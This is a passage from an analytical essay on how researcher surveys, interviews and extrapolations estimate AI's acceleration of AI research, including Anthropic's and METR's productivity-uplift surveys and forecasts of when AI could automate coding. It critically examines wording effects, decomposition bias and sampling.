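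This seems to be the most damaging objection to the argument as an intuition pump. AutomatedCorp would have decades of working time to adapt, so it wouldn't suffer an equivalent penalty, but part of what slows SlowCorp has no counterpart that would speed up AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland had asked readers to ignore SlowCorp's difficulties in spreading work over so many chips. When another commenter found this hard, Greenblatt suggested picturing 10 million chips that each run 50 times as fast. Those chips would let SlowCorp finish a training run in a week, but its methods would still be unsuited to so few people.

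Another commenter questioned the lesson from AlexNet, arguing that progress is limited by the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. The largest models grew along with total compute, so that number may hardly have changed since 2012, and the history doesn't show what happens when such experiments become scarce. Someone else in the discussion guessed that companies test new training algorithms within a factor of 100 of the final scale, because many ideas that help small models fail on large ones.

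Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller models. If it made its training runs 1,000 times smaller, it could run many experiments near its new maximum size. He estimated that this would set the company back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which it would make up in about five months at ten times the usual pace. The commenter agreed that the strategy was plausible but doubted that it would always work, since some methods may show no benefit in models that are too small. Greenblatt also noted that the strong form of the objection implies that past discoveries would be useless for today's much larger models, yet companies still use the transformer.

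A third line of criticism concerned how much the extra workers and their speed would help. One commenter thought a tenfold speedup more likely than a twentyfold one, because a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Greenblatt answered that even with a harsh penalty for parallel work, having 50 times as many workers would equal a fivefold gain in speed, on top of the fiftyfold speed they already have. Another commenter saw the extra speed mainly as more time to think between experiments, since AutomatedCorp's staff would have 50 times as long to consider each result without getting more results, and suspected that the benefit of longer thinking runs out quickly.

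One objection, again based on Amdahl's law, was that faster work on everything else won't help much if progress already depends on rare changes of perspective, such as noticing that everyone has been asking the wrong question. Greenblatt replied that this limits human researchers just as much, and that AutomatedCorp's workers are assumed to be as good as the best humans. He conceded that the first AIs to fully automate research might think less flexibly than people and make up for it with speed and knowledge, in which case this bottleneck could slow them more than it slows humans.

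## Surveys of the speedup researchers say they already get

Forecasters also ask researchers how much today's AI tools already help them. Researchers can answer this from experience, whereas Forethought's interviews and the comparison of SlowCorp with AutomatedCorp require people to imagine companies that nobody has worked in. The answers give a starting level for models such as the AI Futures Model, and answers from several years give a growth rate that forecasters can extend towards the fully automated company.

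Respondents still have to imagine their own job without AI. A programmer who says AI doubles her output is comparing this month with an imagined one in which she would have picked different tasks. The comparison gets harder the longer she has relied on AI.

### A poll of four researchers

In late 2024, AI 2027 asked four researchers at leading AI companies how much AI was speeding up algorithmic progress at their company. The typical answer was about 1.15 times. Lifland later listed five answers, with a median of 1.2: 1.05 to 1.1, 1.15, 1.2, 1.3 and 2. Most were from November 2024, but the lowest came in early 2025 from someone who had left the leading companies.

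Lifland thought even these modest figures were too high. Other answers from at least two respondents suggested that they had confused labor productivity with overall progress. By Greenblatt's formula, staff who work 1.2 times as fast make software progress only 1.1 times as fast, so this confusion could double the apparent gain.

AI 2027 used a multiplier of 1.05 for December 2024, lower than nearly all the answers. A critic worried that cutting a 20% speedup to 5% after seeing the results might hide a real signal. Lifland replied that the team had probably made its estimate mostly independently of the poll. He also said the baselines differed, because the scenario compared the company with one that still had AI from 2023, which the poll left out. The team has since lowered its estimates for that period further.

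The poll had very few respondents, so it mainly shows that people inside the companies thought AI's contribution was small. Eighteen months later, staff at one of those companies gave a much larger figure.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic reports staff surveys in its system cards, the documents it publishes alongside new models.

| Model | Respondents | Reported productivity with AI |
|---|---|---|
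| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Staff among the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool | Median 1.25 |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Median 2, mean over 3 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Fewer than 20 | About 2 |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | About 130 | Geometric mean about 4 |

The rows differ in who answered and in the type of average, so the apparent rise in the gain from 25% to 300% in seven months is not a like-for-like comparison. For Opus 4.5, a few very high answers pulled the mean well above the median.

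A forum post by wunan quotes the AI researcher Hjalmar Wijk, who suspected that the Opus 4.5 figures were inflated. He was still uneasy because the model had nearly maxed out Anthropic's tests of AI research ability, and the company had published very little other evidence against an imminent dramatic acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered models up to Opus 4.6. METR thought the results were little help in judging the level of risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

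The Mythos Preview survey was larger, but Anthropic published neither the wording of the question nor the number of respondents. METR describes it as a Slack poll and gives the number of respondents as 130. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, technical staff estimated their productivity uplift compared with having no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean "on the order of 4×".

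The geometric mean can be 4 even if most employees answered less. If three people answer 2 and a fourth answers 32, the median is 2 and the geometric mean is 4. The geometric mean is a sensible average if people's errors are multiplicative, so that they are as likely to double the true figure as to halve it. If they mostly overestimate, it is too high.

Anthropic also asked 18 employees whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One thought it already could. Four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three more months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would drop if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't do so this time. It didn't report any such discussions about the fourfold figure either.

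Staff impressions had already been too favorable in a related case. In the first weeks of internal use, several people claimed that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up and found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. Anthropic only checked the positive claims, so it wouldn't have found contributions that people underrated.

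Anthropic took the fourfold figure seriously but estimated that AI had less than doubled the pace of overall progress. By August 2026 it was less confident in that estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a public report in which Anthropic said AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher.

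Anthropic has continued to question its staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR drew on employee surveys and about 15 interviews for its assessment that autumn.

### Why a fourfold gain would be alarming

Greenblatt didn't believe that Mythos Preview was giving Anthropic a fourfold serial labor acceleration, which is the most natural reading of the figure. In his essay for Redwood Research, he estimated about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. He had low confidence in this estimate, but thought that Anthropic employees who had considered the question carefully would also give a number closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

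By his formula, a labor acceleration of 1.55 makes software progress 1.27 times as fast and overall progress 1.18 times as fast. This fits the 1.15 to 1.3 he expected for 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

If Greenblatt became convinced of the fourfold figure, he would expect an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's coding staff, in about 1.3 years instead of four, and AI parity with humans in AI research in about 2.5 years instead of five. His estimates would change mostly because he would conclude that AI was already closer to automating the whole job than he had realised, and very little because he expected faster progress.

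The missing details bothered Greenblatt because the survey was almost the only direct public evidence of how much Mythos Preview accelerated research. Outsiders couldn't use the model, and it seemed far better than any they could use. He wanted to know what Anthropic had asked and how long people had spent on their answers. He also couldn't tell whether the company believed the figure. Anthropic had called it consistent with its internal experience of the model, which could mean either that staff really were four times as productive or that the model felt very useful.

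Greenblatt was estimating the effect of a model he couldn't use at a company he didn't work for, so his estimate of 1.55 is also uncertain. But 1.55 and 4 could both be right if employees were thinking of how long their current tasks would have taken by hand.

### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers and asked them separately about the speed and the value of their work. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers.

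METR found participants through GitHub, university and conference directories, X, and its own staff and their contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, compared with a much higher share of METR's staff and contacts. People with unusual views about AI may have been especially willing to start and finish a long survey. About 70% of participants were paid, $200 on average. The average respondent had programmed for 12 years, but had used AI for programming for only 19 months and AI agents for seven months.

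Three of the main questions were about value, and each resembles one of Greenblatt's notions of uplift, applied to a single person.

| What METR asked respondents to estimate | Closest notion |
|---|---|
| How long they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's | Serial labor acceleration |
| How many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to replace them | Parallel labor acceleration |
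| What fraction of the value they would have produced without AI | Serial labor acceleration, inverted |
| How much longer their tasks would have taken without AI | Current work acceleration |

The medians for the three value questions were between 1.4 and 2, while the median for speed was 3.

METR expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figure, because people with AI take on tasks they would otherwise skip. Suppose an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI doesn't affect the other 36 hours, the same week's work would take 156 hours without it, a speed uplift of 3.9. But the website may add almost nothing to the value of the research. METR expected many such cases and was surprised that the gap between speed and value wasn't larger.

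If the Anthropic poll measured speed, METR's results provide a way to convert it to value. METR's median speed of 3 is a gain of 2 over working without AI, and its value gains of 0.4 to 1 are a fifth to a half of that. Applying the same fractions to Anthropic's speed of 4 gives a value uplift of 1.6 to 2.5, and Greenblatt's 1.55 is just below that range. The conversion is rough because METR's respondents did different work with weaker models, but differing definitions of uplift could explain much of the disagreement.

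#### How consistent the answers are

Someone who would need two months without AI to match last month's output would presumably produce about half as much value in one month without it. The first and third value questions should therefore give the same uplift, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy. METR also expected the question about copies to give a higher figure, because several people working in parallel have to coordinate, but it didn't clearly find this.

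The answers to different value questions correlated moderately, and METR considers them broadly consistent. METR removed ten of the original 359 respondents because their answers had many problems, such as a logically impossible work schedule. About a third of respondents raised no flags. These checks remove careless answers, but a person can be consistently wrong about how much AI helps.

METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median respondent would give up 29% of their salary. METR treats this as weak evidence, though it seems consistent with a large gain. Employers capture much of the value of an employee's extra output, so the employee might pay little for a very useful tool. METR also used an AI model to estimate salaries from respondents' employers and locations, and some respondents offered more than their estimated wage.

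#### Reasons to think the answers are too high

METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group. They know that developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated the effect of AI on their speed by about 40 percentage points. Knowing this may have made their estimates more accurate, or too cautious. They may also do different tasks, or have less freedom to switch to the tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation but can't tell from the survey which is right.

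Reported gains were higher among people who used AI more, had used it longer or worked at start-ups. Experience with the tools may increase the gains, but larger gains also lead people to use the tools more. Lifland had predicted in 2025 that people outside the leading AI companies would report larger speedups, because their work depends less on compute and more often starts from scratch. If he is right, METR's sample overstates the gains at the leading companies, which matter most for the progress multiplier.

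METR looked closely at seven people who had given an uplift of at least 10 on two or more of the value questions. It could see public output from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change because that output showed no enormous increase in valuable work. Two others described AI agents doing things that METR doubted the agents could do. A fifth seemed to have agents completing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this had increased the quantity of output more than its value. METR had too little information to judge the last two.

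Seven of 349 respondents can't shift the median much, so this check matters mostly for averages that extreme answers can pull up, such as the geometric mean in Anthropic's poll. Anthropic reported no similar check.

#### Answers for other years

METR also asked one of the value questions about March 2025 and March 2027. The median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3 in 2025, reported 2 in 2026 and expected 2.5 in 2027. These figures have an advantage over Anthropic's series because the same people answered the same question for each year. But the 2025 figure depends on memory, and the 2027 figure is a forecast. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show how accurate their forecasts are.

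### Extending the trend to full automation

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) used present uplift to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. They had previously used the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knows how long those tasks must be before a company could do without human programmers. They find it easier to estimate how large the coding uplift would be at that point.

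Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help, so subtracting one leaves the part that AI contributes:

uplift after t months = 1 + (uplift now − 1) × 2^(t / doubling time)

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a coding uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The uplift would then be 3 after five months, 5 after ten, 9 after 15 and 17 after 20. It would reach 20 after 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, in May 2028.

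The endpoint of 20 is a judgment. The full AI Futures Model puts it at 32 in the median case, but the team expects the true value to be somewhat lower because the model leaves out that AI can be less efficient than people at coding tasks. Using 32 instead would delay the Automated Coder by less than four months, because uplift is growing so fast by then.

Kokotajlo based the starting level on several conflicting sources. The lowest figure, 1.04, came from METR's second trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider that trial's results unreliable and probably too low in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The highest figure, 4, came from Anthropic. Kokotajlo also had a private estimate of 1.7 from Greenblatt, which covered all labor in AI research, not only coding.

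Kokotajlo started his estimate of the growth rate from Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift minus one rose from 0.25 in the Sonnet 4.5 survey to 3 in the Mythos Preview survey seven months later, a twelvefold increase that implies a doubling about every two months. But Mythos Preview was more capable than Anthropic's earlier trend predicted. Lifland and colleagues correct for this by dating the model to when the trend would have reached its level, which raises the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months because Lifland and Greenblatt had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

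#### Does a constant bias matter?

Kokotajlo accepts that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this doesn't undermine the growth rate unless the bias has increased significantly. Whether he is right depends on what it means for a bias to stay constant. The table applies three kinds of exaggeration equally to both surveys, before the correction for Mythos Preview.

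| What employees do | True uplift with Sonnet 4.5 | True uplift with Mythos Preview | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report accurately | 1.25 | 4 | 2.0 months |
| Triple the part above one | 1.08 | 2 | 2.0 months |
| Add 20% to the whole uplift | 1.04 | 3.3 | 1.2 months |
| Square the true uplift | 1.12 | 2 | 2.3 months |

In the second row, the bias cancels exactly. In the third, the true trend is faster than the reported one, because a bias of a fixed percentage accounts for most of a small reported gain but little of a large one. In the last row, the true trend is slightly slower. So the claim holds reasonably well for a constant bias.

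A constant bias changes the starting level, but halving the amount by which today's uplift exceeds 1 delays the Automated Coder by only one doubling time. The next table gives the months until uplift reaches 20.

| Coding uplift now | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 23 | 33 | 53 |
| 1.55 | 18 | 26 | 41 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 | 34 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 21 |

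The forecast is more vulnerable to a bias that grows, and there is good reason to expect one. METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current tasks would take without AI. As AI improves, they take on more tasks that would not have been worth doing without it, so their speed uplift rises faster than the value of their work.

If the 1.25 for Sonnet 4.5 was accurate but the true figure for Mythos Preview was Greenblatt's 1.75 for research engineering, uplift minus one would have tripled instead of growing twelvefold. With the same correction for Mythos Preview, uplift minus one would double about every eight months, and the Automated Coder would arrive around mid-2029, a year later than in Kokotajlo's calculation.

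The two surveys are also hard to compare. Anthropic drew the first from its heaviest Claude Code users and the second from a larger group of staff, who may benefit less, so the speedup could have grown faster than the figures suggest. But the AI Futures Project compares a median from the first survey with a geometric mean from the second, which probably exaggerates the growth, and two data points aren't enough to tell which effect is larger.

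METR's survey avoids this problem by asking the same people about each year. Their median uplift minus one rose from 0.3 to 1 between March 2025 and March 2026, doubling about every seven months. At that rate it would reach 19, the Automated Coder's level, in August 2028, only three months after Kokotajlo's date. But the respondents expected much slower growth, from 1 to 1.5 over the following year, and at that rate it would reach 19 in 2033. Most of them don't work at leading AI companies, and they were estimating the value of all their work rather than their coding speed, so neither date is a forecast of the same quantity as Kokotajlo's.

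#### Comparison with other forecasts

The AI Futures Project also extrapolated from the revenue of the leading AI company and from the length of tasks AI can complete. The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found striking because he had guessed the inputs without calculating the results. The team admits it may have subconsciously chosen inputs that fit its existing views, and Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before settling on his own uplift inputs. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be.

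Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, said the trend might slow because AI's poor judgment and unreliable behavior already limit how much it helps. If judgment and reliability improve more slowly than technical skill, they could increasingly limit uplift.

By November the team was more worried that it had been too cautious. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated self-reported labor uplift to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher, a more advanced system than the Automated Coder, would arrive, and got mid-2028. They warned that the self-reports might be too high, but also that uplift might grow faster than the exponential they assumed. From METR's assessment of Anthropic, they inferred that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive model forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

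By Greenblatt's formula, with his preferred labor exponent, overall progress at 1.7 times the usual pace requires staff to work about 3.7 times as fast. With his higher exponent of 0.7, they would need to work 2.8 times as fast. If the inference from METR's assessment is right, labor uplift by the autumn was well above Greenblatt's spring estimate of 1.55, and the figure from his preferred exponent is close to the 4 that Anthropic's staff had reported in April. Newer models can account for some of the increase, so this doesn't show that the staff were right in April.

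## How wording and limited experience shape the answers

The five researchers Forethought interviewed gave direct estimates of the overall speedup that average about 5. But Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated that the same researchers' estimates for separate improvements, such as experiments without bugs, multiply to about 14. If the two forecasters had used 14 instead of 5 in the later steps of their calculation, they would have derived a multiplier of 70 instead of 25 from the interviews for the superhuman AI researcher.

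### Why the parts multiply to more than the whole

For each researcher, the next table shows the product of the midpoints of their estimates for four improvements: no bugs, better-designed experiments, smaller experiments, and better allocation of people and compute.

| Researcher | Four estimates multiplied | Direct answer for the shortest span |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 2 | About 9 | 3.3 |
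| 3 | About 2,800 | 20 |
| 4 | More than 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Researcher 2 only compared the other improvements with fixing bugs, so the product of 9 is based on assuming that all four help equally. Researcher 4 gave no number for smaller experiments, and the product of 10 excludes them. With those two choices, the geometric mean of the products is about 15, close to Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure.

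Most of the gap comes from Researcher 3. Without that person, the products average about 4 and the direct answers 3.5. Adding this one researcher to the other four raises the average product to 15, even on a logarithmic scale. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts' forecasts contain extreme errors so often that an average may never stabilize, however many forecasts it includes. The medians also differ, at 9 for the products and 3.3 for the direct answers, although the 9 is the product that involves the most guesswork.

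Researcher 5's product is lower than the direct answer, but the two are consistent. The list covered only ways to get around a shortage of compute, so the product leaves out the time saved by faster coding and analysis. The same omission makes Researcher 3's product of 2,800 even harder to reconcile with a direct answer of 20.

Some of the excess comes from overlap between the improvements. A well-designed experiment is often a smaller one, so a company that has already improved its designs gains less from shrinking its experiments. Multiplying the estimates can also compound their errors, which is especially risky when the errors are correlated, according to *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*. The errors here seem likely to be correlated, since Researcher 3 gave high figures for all four improvements and Researcher 5 gave low ones for all four. Someone who overrates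 each of four factors by 50% gets a product about five times the true value. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the product would typically be off by a factor of a little over two.

Three of the four estimates also apply only to the experimental part of a project. In the 20-day project described earlier, AI workers who do all the human steps 30 times as fast need 8.4 days, eight of them for running the experiment. Researcher 3's estimates for bugs, design and smaller experiments multiply to about 90, which would cut the eight days to about two hours. But the human steps would still take 0.4 days, so the whole project would be only 17 times as fast. The restriction hardly matters for small estimates, because halving the eight days makes the project 1.9 times as fast.

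#### Did the list raise the answers?

People tend to judge something as larger or more likely once they see its parts. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description of the same event gets a higher probability. For example, people think someone is more likely to have died of "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" than of "natural causes". Spelling out the alternatives to an event makes the event seem less likely. Physicians showed the same inconsistency when they judged a patient's case, so expertise doesn't prevent it.

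Tversky and Koehler studied probabilities, which add up across separate possibilities, so their theory applies to multiplied speedups only by analogy. But Forethought's script could easily have produced such an effect. The interviewers discussed bottlenecks before they asked about the overall pace, so the researchers had obstacles in mind when they gave their direct answers. The interviewers read out their list of possible improvements only afterwards, so the researchers were thinking about improvements when they gave their separate answers. The direct average of 5 could be too low for the same reason that 14 is too high. Interviewers could test this by reversing the order for half of a larger group.

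Tversky and Koehler also found that the inconsistency was less pronounced when people estimated frequencies, so it may be better to ask researchers how many of their last 20 experiments were ruined by a bug. The researchers would only have to remember the experiments, and the interviewer could work out how much preventing bugs would help.

#### Which figure deserves more trust

Forecasters often split a hard question into easier ones, but doing so doesn't necessarily make 14 the better estimate. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reanalysed two published studies and found that splitting improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain values, but not on six problems without them. The method works best for quantities in the millions or in units that people don't normally use. A progress multiplier is unfamiliar, but 5 and 14 are not extreme numbers.

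*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a review of this research, mentions critics who argue that multiplying makes forecasters underestimate the probability of events. A long chain of probabilities shrinks towards zero because each is below one. Speedups are above one, so adding a fifth or sixth plausible improvement can only raise the total. AI 2027's own decomposition, which gave 417, had the same problem.

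The direct answers are the better starting point, mainly because they don't count the same gain twice. They still depend on how the interviewers described the scenario, and five interviews are too few to measure how much a different description would have changed them.

### Two descriptions of full automation

A much larger survey did compare descriptions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

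The forecast date for machines doing every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task. The two dates should be similar, since an occupation consists largely of tasks. If anything, occupations should come first, because a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The first survey in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), also found much later dates for occupations, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke of one sample.

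Grace and colleagues don't know why answers differed between the question about tasks and the one about occupations. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read about occupations, or thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was about feasibility.

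Earlier questions may also have affected the answers. Respondents considered four specific occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then named one they expected to be among the last to be automated, so they had hard cases in mind just before they gave a date. Forethought's list of improvements led its interviewees to think of easy gains, so the two studies may show the same effect in opposite directions.

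Even the format of the answer changed the forecast. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents how likely a milestone was within a given number of years, and the other half how many years it would take for the milestone to reach a given probability. For automating all tasks, the 50% point was 34 years away in the first format and 17 in the second. The AI Futures Project cites these effects as a reason to build its own forecast instead of relying on experts. It suspects that most of them haven't thought much about the question.

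The survey also included an argument close to the one behind the progress multiplier, that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. But when Grace and colleagues asked about the outcome itself, the median respondent gave explosive progress only a 20% chance within two years of machines mastering every task, and an 80% chance within thirty. The answers can be consistent because the time limits differ, but quoting only one could make researchers look either worried or relaxed. The answers have been stable, with nearly the same medians in similar surveys in 2016 and 2022, but this doesn't show that they are right.

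A multiplier question can be worded in just as many ways. The number 30 appears twice in Forethought's question, and respondents may have used it as a starting point. Grace and colleagues describe an extreme case from a related study, in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival. Their answers differed nearly a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included the odds of other unlikely events as examples.

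#### Imagining the last decade with less

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate how much AI progress would have been lost if only half as much of some input had been available over the previous decade. The inputs were researcher effort, the fall in computing costs, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have reduced progress most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have reduced it least.

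The survey's ranking of compute above labor is weak evidence about which input matters more, because the two cuts were not the same size. For computing costs, "half" meant half as far on a logarithmic scale. If the cost of computation had fallen a hundredfold, respondents had to imagine that it fell only tenfold, which would leave it ten times as expensive by the end of the decade. Greenblatt's formula gives labor slightly more weight than compute, yet it predicts that halving labor speed would slow software progress to 68% of its usual pace, while cutting compute to a tenth would slow it to 35%.

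The answers were also noisy. Far more people than Grace and colleagues expected answered 0% or 100%, meaning that losing half of an input would have made no difference or would have stopped all progress, and they suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question. Still, asking about a halved input in a decade that respondents remember is sensible, because many of them have worked on small teams and know what a shortage of people is like. It is harder to estimate the effect of extra labor from their answers, because losing half the labor may slow research more than doubling it speeds research up.

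### What researchers have and haven't experienced

Forethought's scenario increases labor 900-fold, or nearly ten doublings. A researcher whose team has grown eightfold has experienced three doublings, usually over several years while compute also increased.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was running coding agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labor. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than people worked. The ratio measures hours rather than output. Of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced.

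OpenAI's researchers therefore have experience with several tireless AI assistants that write code and monitor experiments, but much less with AI that decides which experiments to run. They also have a hard time separating the effect of the agents from the effect of more chips. Each researcher who runs experiments now runs more than before, but OpenAI notes that its compute has also grown a lot.

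Each kind of experience bears on a different part of the thought experiment.

| Experience | What it helps to estimate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Having more or fewer chips | How much one person's work depends on compute | What happens when a whole company is short of compute |
| Being on a growing team | The costs of dividing and coordinating work | Whether those costs keep rising with 30 copies of everyone |
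| Using coding agents | The gain from faster coding and debugging | The gain from AI that chooses experiments |
| Working with an outstanding colleague | The value of research taste | A company where everyone is that good |
| Waiting a month for a training run | What people can usefully do while chips are busy | A workplace where every one-day experiment feels that long |

The last row comes closest to the scenario's strangest feature, the long waits such fast workers would face. Researchers who have waited for long training runs know whether they used the time to plan a better experiment or mostly ran out of useful things to do. Forethought's script didn't include a question about how interviewees had spent that time.

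When people lack relevant experience, they presumably rely on their general views about how research works. Tetlock and Lebow studied how professional observers of world politics judge alternative histories in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2017). Experts who were strongly committed to a general theory and preferred settled explanations were more likely to reject the idea that events their theory explained could easily have turned out differently.

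The finding applies only loosely to AI researchers, because they are imagining a future rather than revising a past. But if they reason in the same way, someone who believes that compute drives progress will imagine the 900-fold workforce waiting for chips, and someone who believes that research taste drives it will imagine the workforce choosing brilliant experiments. Their multipliers would mostly reflect the theories they already held. Answers about small changes, such as having a tenth of the compute, should be less affected, because people can check them against their own experience.

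### Who gets asked

Most of the figures in AI 2027's calculation come from people its forecasters could easily reach: friends at AI companies, safety researchers on Slack, and Forethought's professional contacts. Grace and colleagues sampled more carefully. They emailed about 20,000 authors, described the survey vaguely so that people with strong views wouldn't be more likely to take part, and offered most recipients $50. About 15% responded, and checks for response bias found nothing that would change the results much.

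Even a good sample of researchers who publish at conferences has limited experience to draw on. Most of them have never worked at a leading AI company, and they don't know how its teams share chips or how many ideas are waiting to be tested. Five insiders may know more about this than thousands of outsiders. But insiders who know each other have often heard the same arguments, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

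Insiders also have a stake in the answer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff as some of the best evidence that AI progress is accelerating, though it adds that the figure is probably too high. The same list includes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's forecast of a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Readers may mistake several such items for independent evidence when they come from people who work together.

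Insiders' stake in their company can push their answers up or down. A high figure makes the company's product look good, but Anthropic's safety policy counts a doubling of overall progress as a dramatic acceleration, so Anthropic also has a reason to prefer a low figure. An employee who fills in a quick Slack poll may think of neither incentive. It would be a mistake to correct insiders' answers by a fixed amount for self-interest without evidence of which way it pushes them.

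### Better ways to ask

METR recommends that AI companies ask about the value of people's work instead of the speed of their tasks. This would keep low-value tasks from inflating the answers, but METR considers value harder to think about than speed, and its own respondents' answers to the value questions didn't fully agree. A company's research could also speed up in ways that no individual would report, for instance if AI agents made discoveries on their own or managers reorganised teams around them.

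METR also suggests asking managers, or staff who study productivity, because they are closer to decisions about how much AI tools are worth. A manager can compare several people's output and may notice when a lot of new code hasn't moved a project forward. But managers don't see how long each task takes, and one who has argued for a large AI budget may not want to report a small gain. METR expects these groups to give more accurate answers but hasn't measured whether they do.

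A more ambitious idea from METR is to ask people how much money they would accept to give up their AI tools for a month, and then take the tools away from some of them. People would have a reason to answer carefully, and those who lost access would find out what working without AI is like. Their colleagues would still have AI, so the experiment would measure what it is worth to one person, not to the company.

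In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt puts less weight on a representative sample than on hearing from employees who understand exactly how the notions of uplift differ and are interested in AI forecasting. AI 2027's poll shows why that understanding matters. It asked for the "productivity multiplier on algorithmic progress", which may have contributed to respondents' confusion between labor and progress. Lifland later said he would correct the answers less if respondents had explained how they got from one to the other, and if he had counted only those who understood the difference well and adjusted for it reasonably.

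Such a filter removes confused answers, but it can also remove answers that disagree with the forecaster. If the forecaster decides which adjustments are reasonable, the people who pass will tend to share the forecaster's model. Employees who follow AI forecasting have probably also read the forecasts their answers are supposed to inform. A survey could limit the problem by testing whether respondents understand the terms before asking for estimates, and by also publishing the answers of those who fail the test.

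Greenblatt would also like a third party to survey employees, managers and leaders at several companies, so that the results are comparable. An outside organisation could fix the questions in advance and publish results that a company might prefer to leave out. Failing that, he wants companies to publish the exact question and say how long people spent on it. Readers could then tell whether "4x" referred to tasks, value or something vaguer, though neither step would make respondents better at imagining their work without AI.

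Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, including staff surveys. Some of their sample questions ask for a percentage speedup on a task or for hours saved per week, so they have the weakness that METR's value questions are meant to avoid. Chan and colleagues also note that people may stop noticing how much AI helps once they get used to it, and may stop counting a task as part of their job once AI has fully taken it over. A survey could then show the gains from AI falling while automation was advancing.

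Several of their other metrics don't rely on anyone's impression:

- **Time tracking:** Software could record how long researchers spend on coding, experiments and checking AI's work. It would replace guesses about where the hours go, but it would miss ideas that come to people away from their screens, and hours don't measure how good the work is.
- **Headcount and spending:** A company could report the number of its researchers and the share of its research budget that goes to compute. A rising share might mean that AI is replacing labor, but also that the company has simply bought more chips.
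- **Compute efficiency:** Evaluators could measure how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same performance. This is close to the software progress in AI 2027's multiplier, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from AI's help.

Regular measurement would help with all of these. Kokotajlo has said that he would rather extrapolate from a good study of coding uplift repeated every six months than from the length of tasks AI can do. Repeating the same questions would make changes easier to interpret, though the answers could still mislead if people's work had changed in the meantime. Forecasters could also give randomly chosen groups different versions of the same question, as Grace and colleagues did. If one version of the 30-copies scenario produced a median of 3 and another a median of 10, readers would at least know how much the answer depended on the wording.

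## Controlled trials that measured a slowdown where developers felt a speedup

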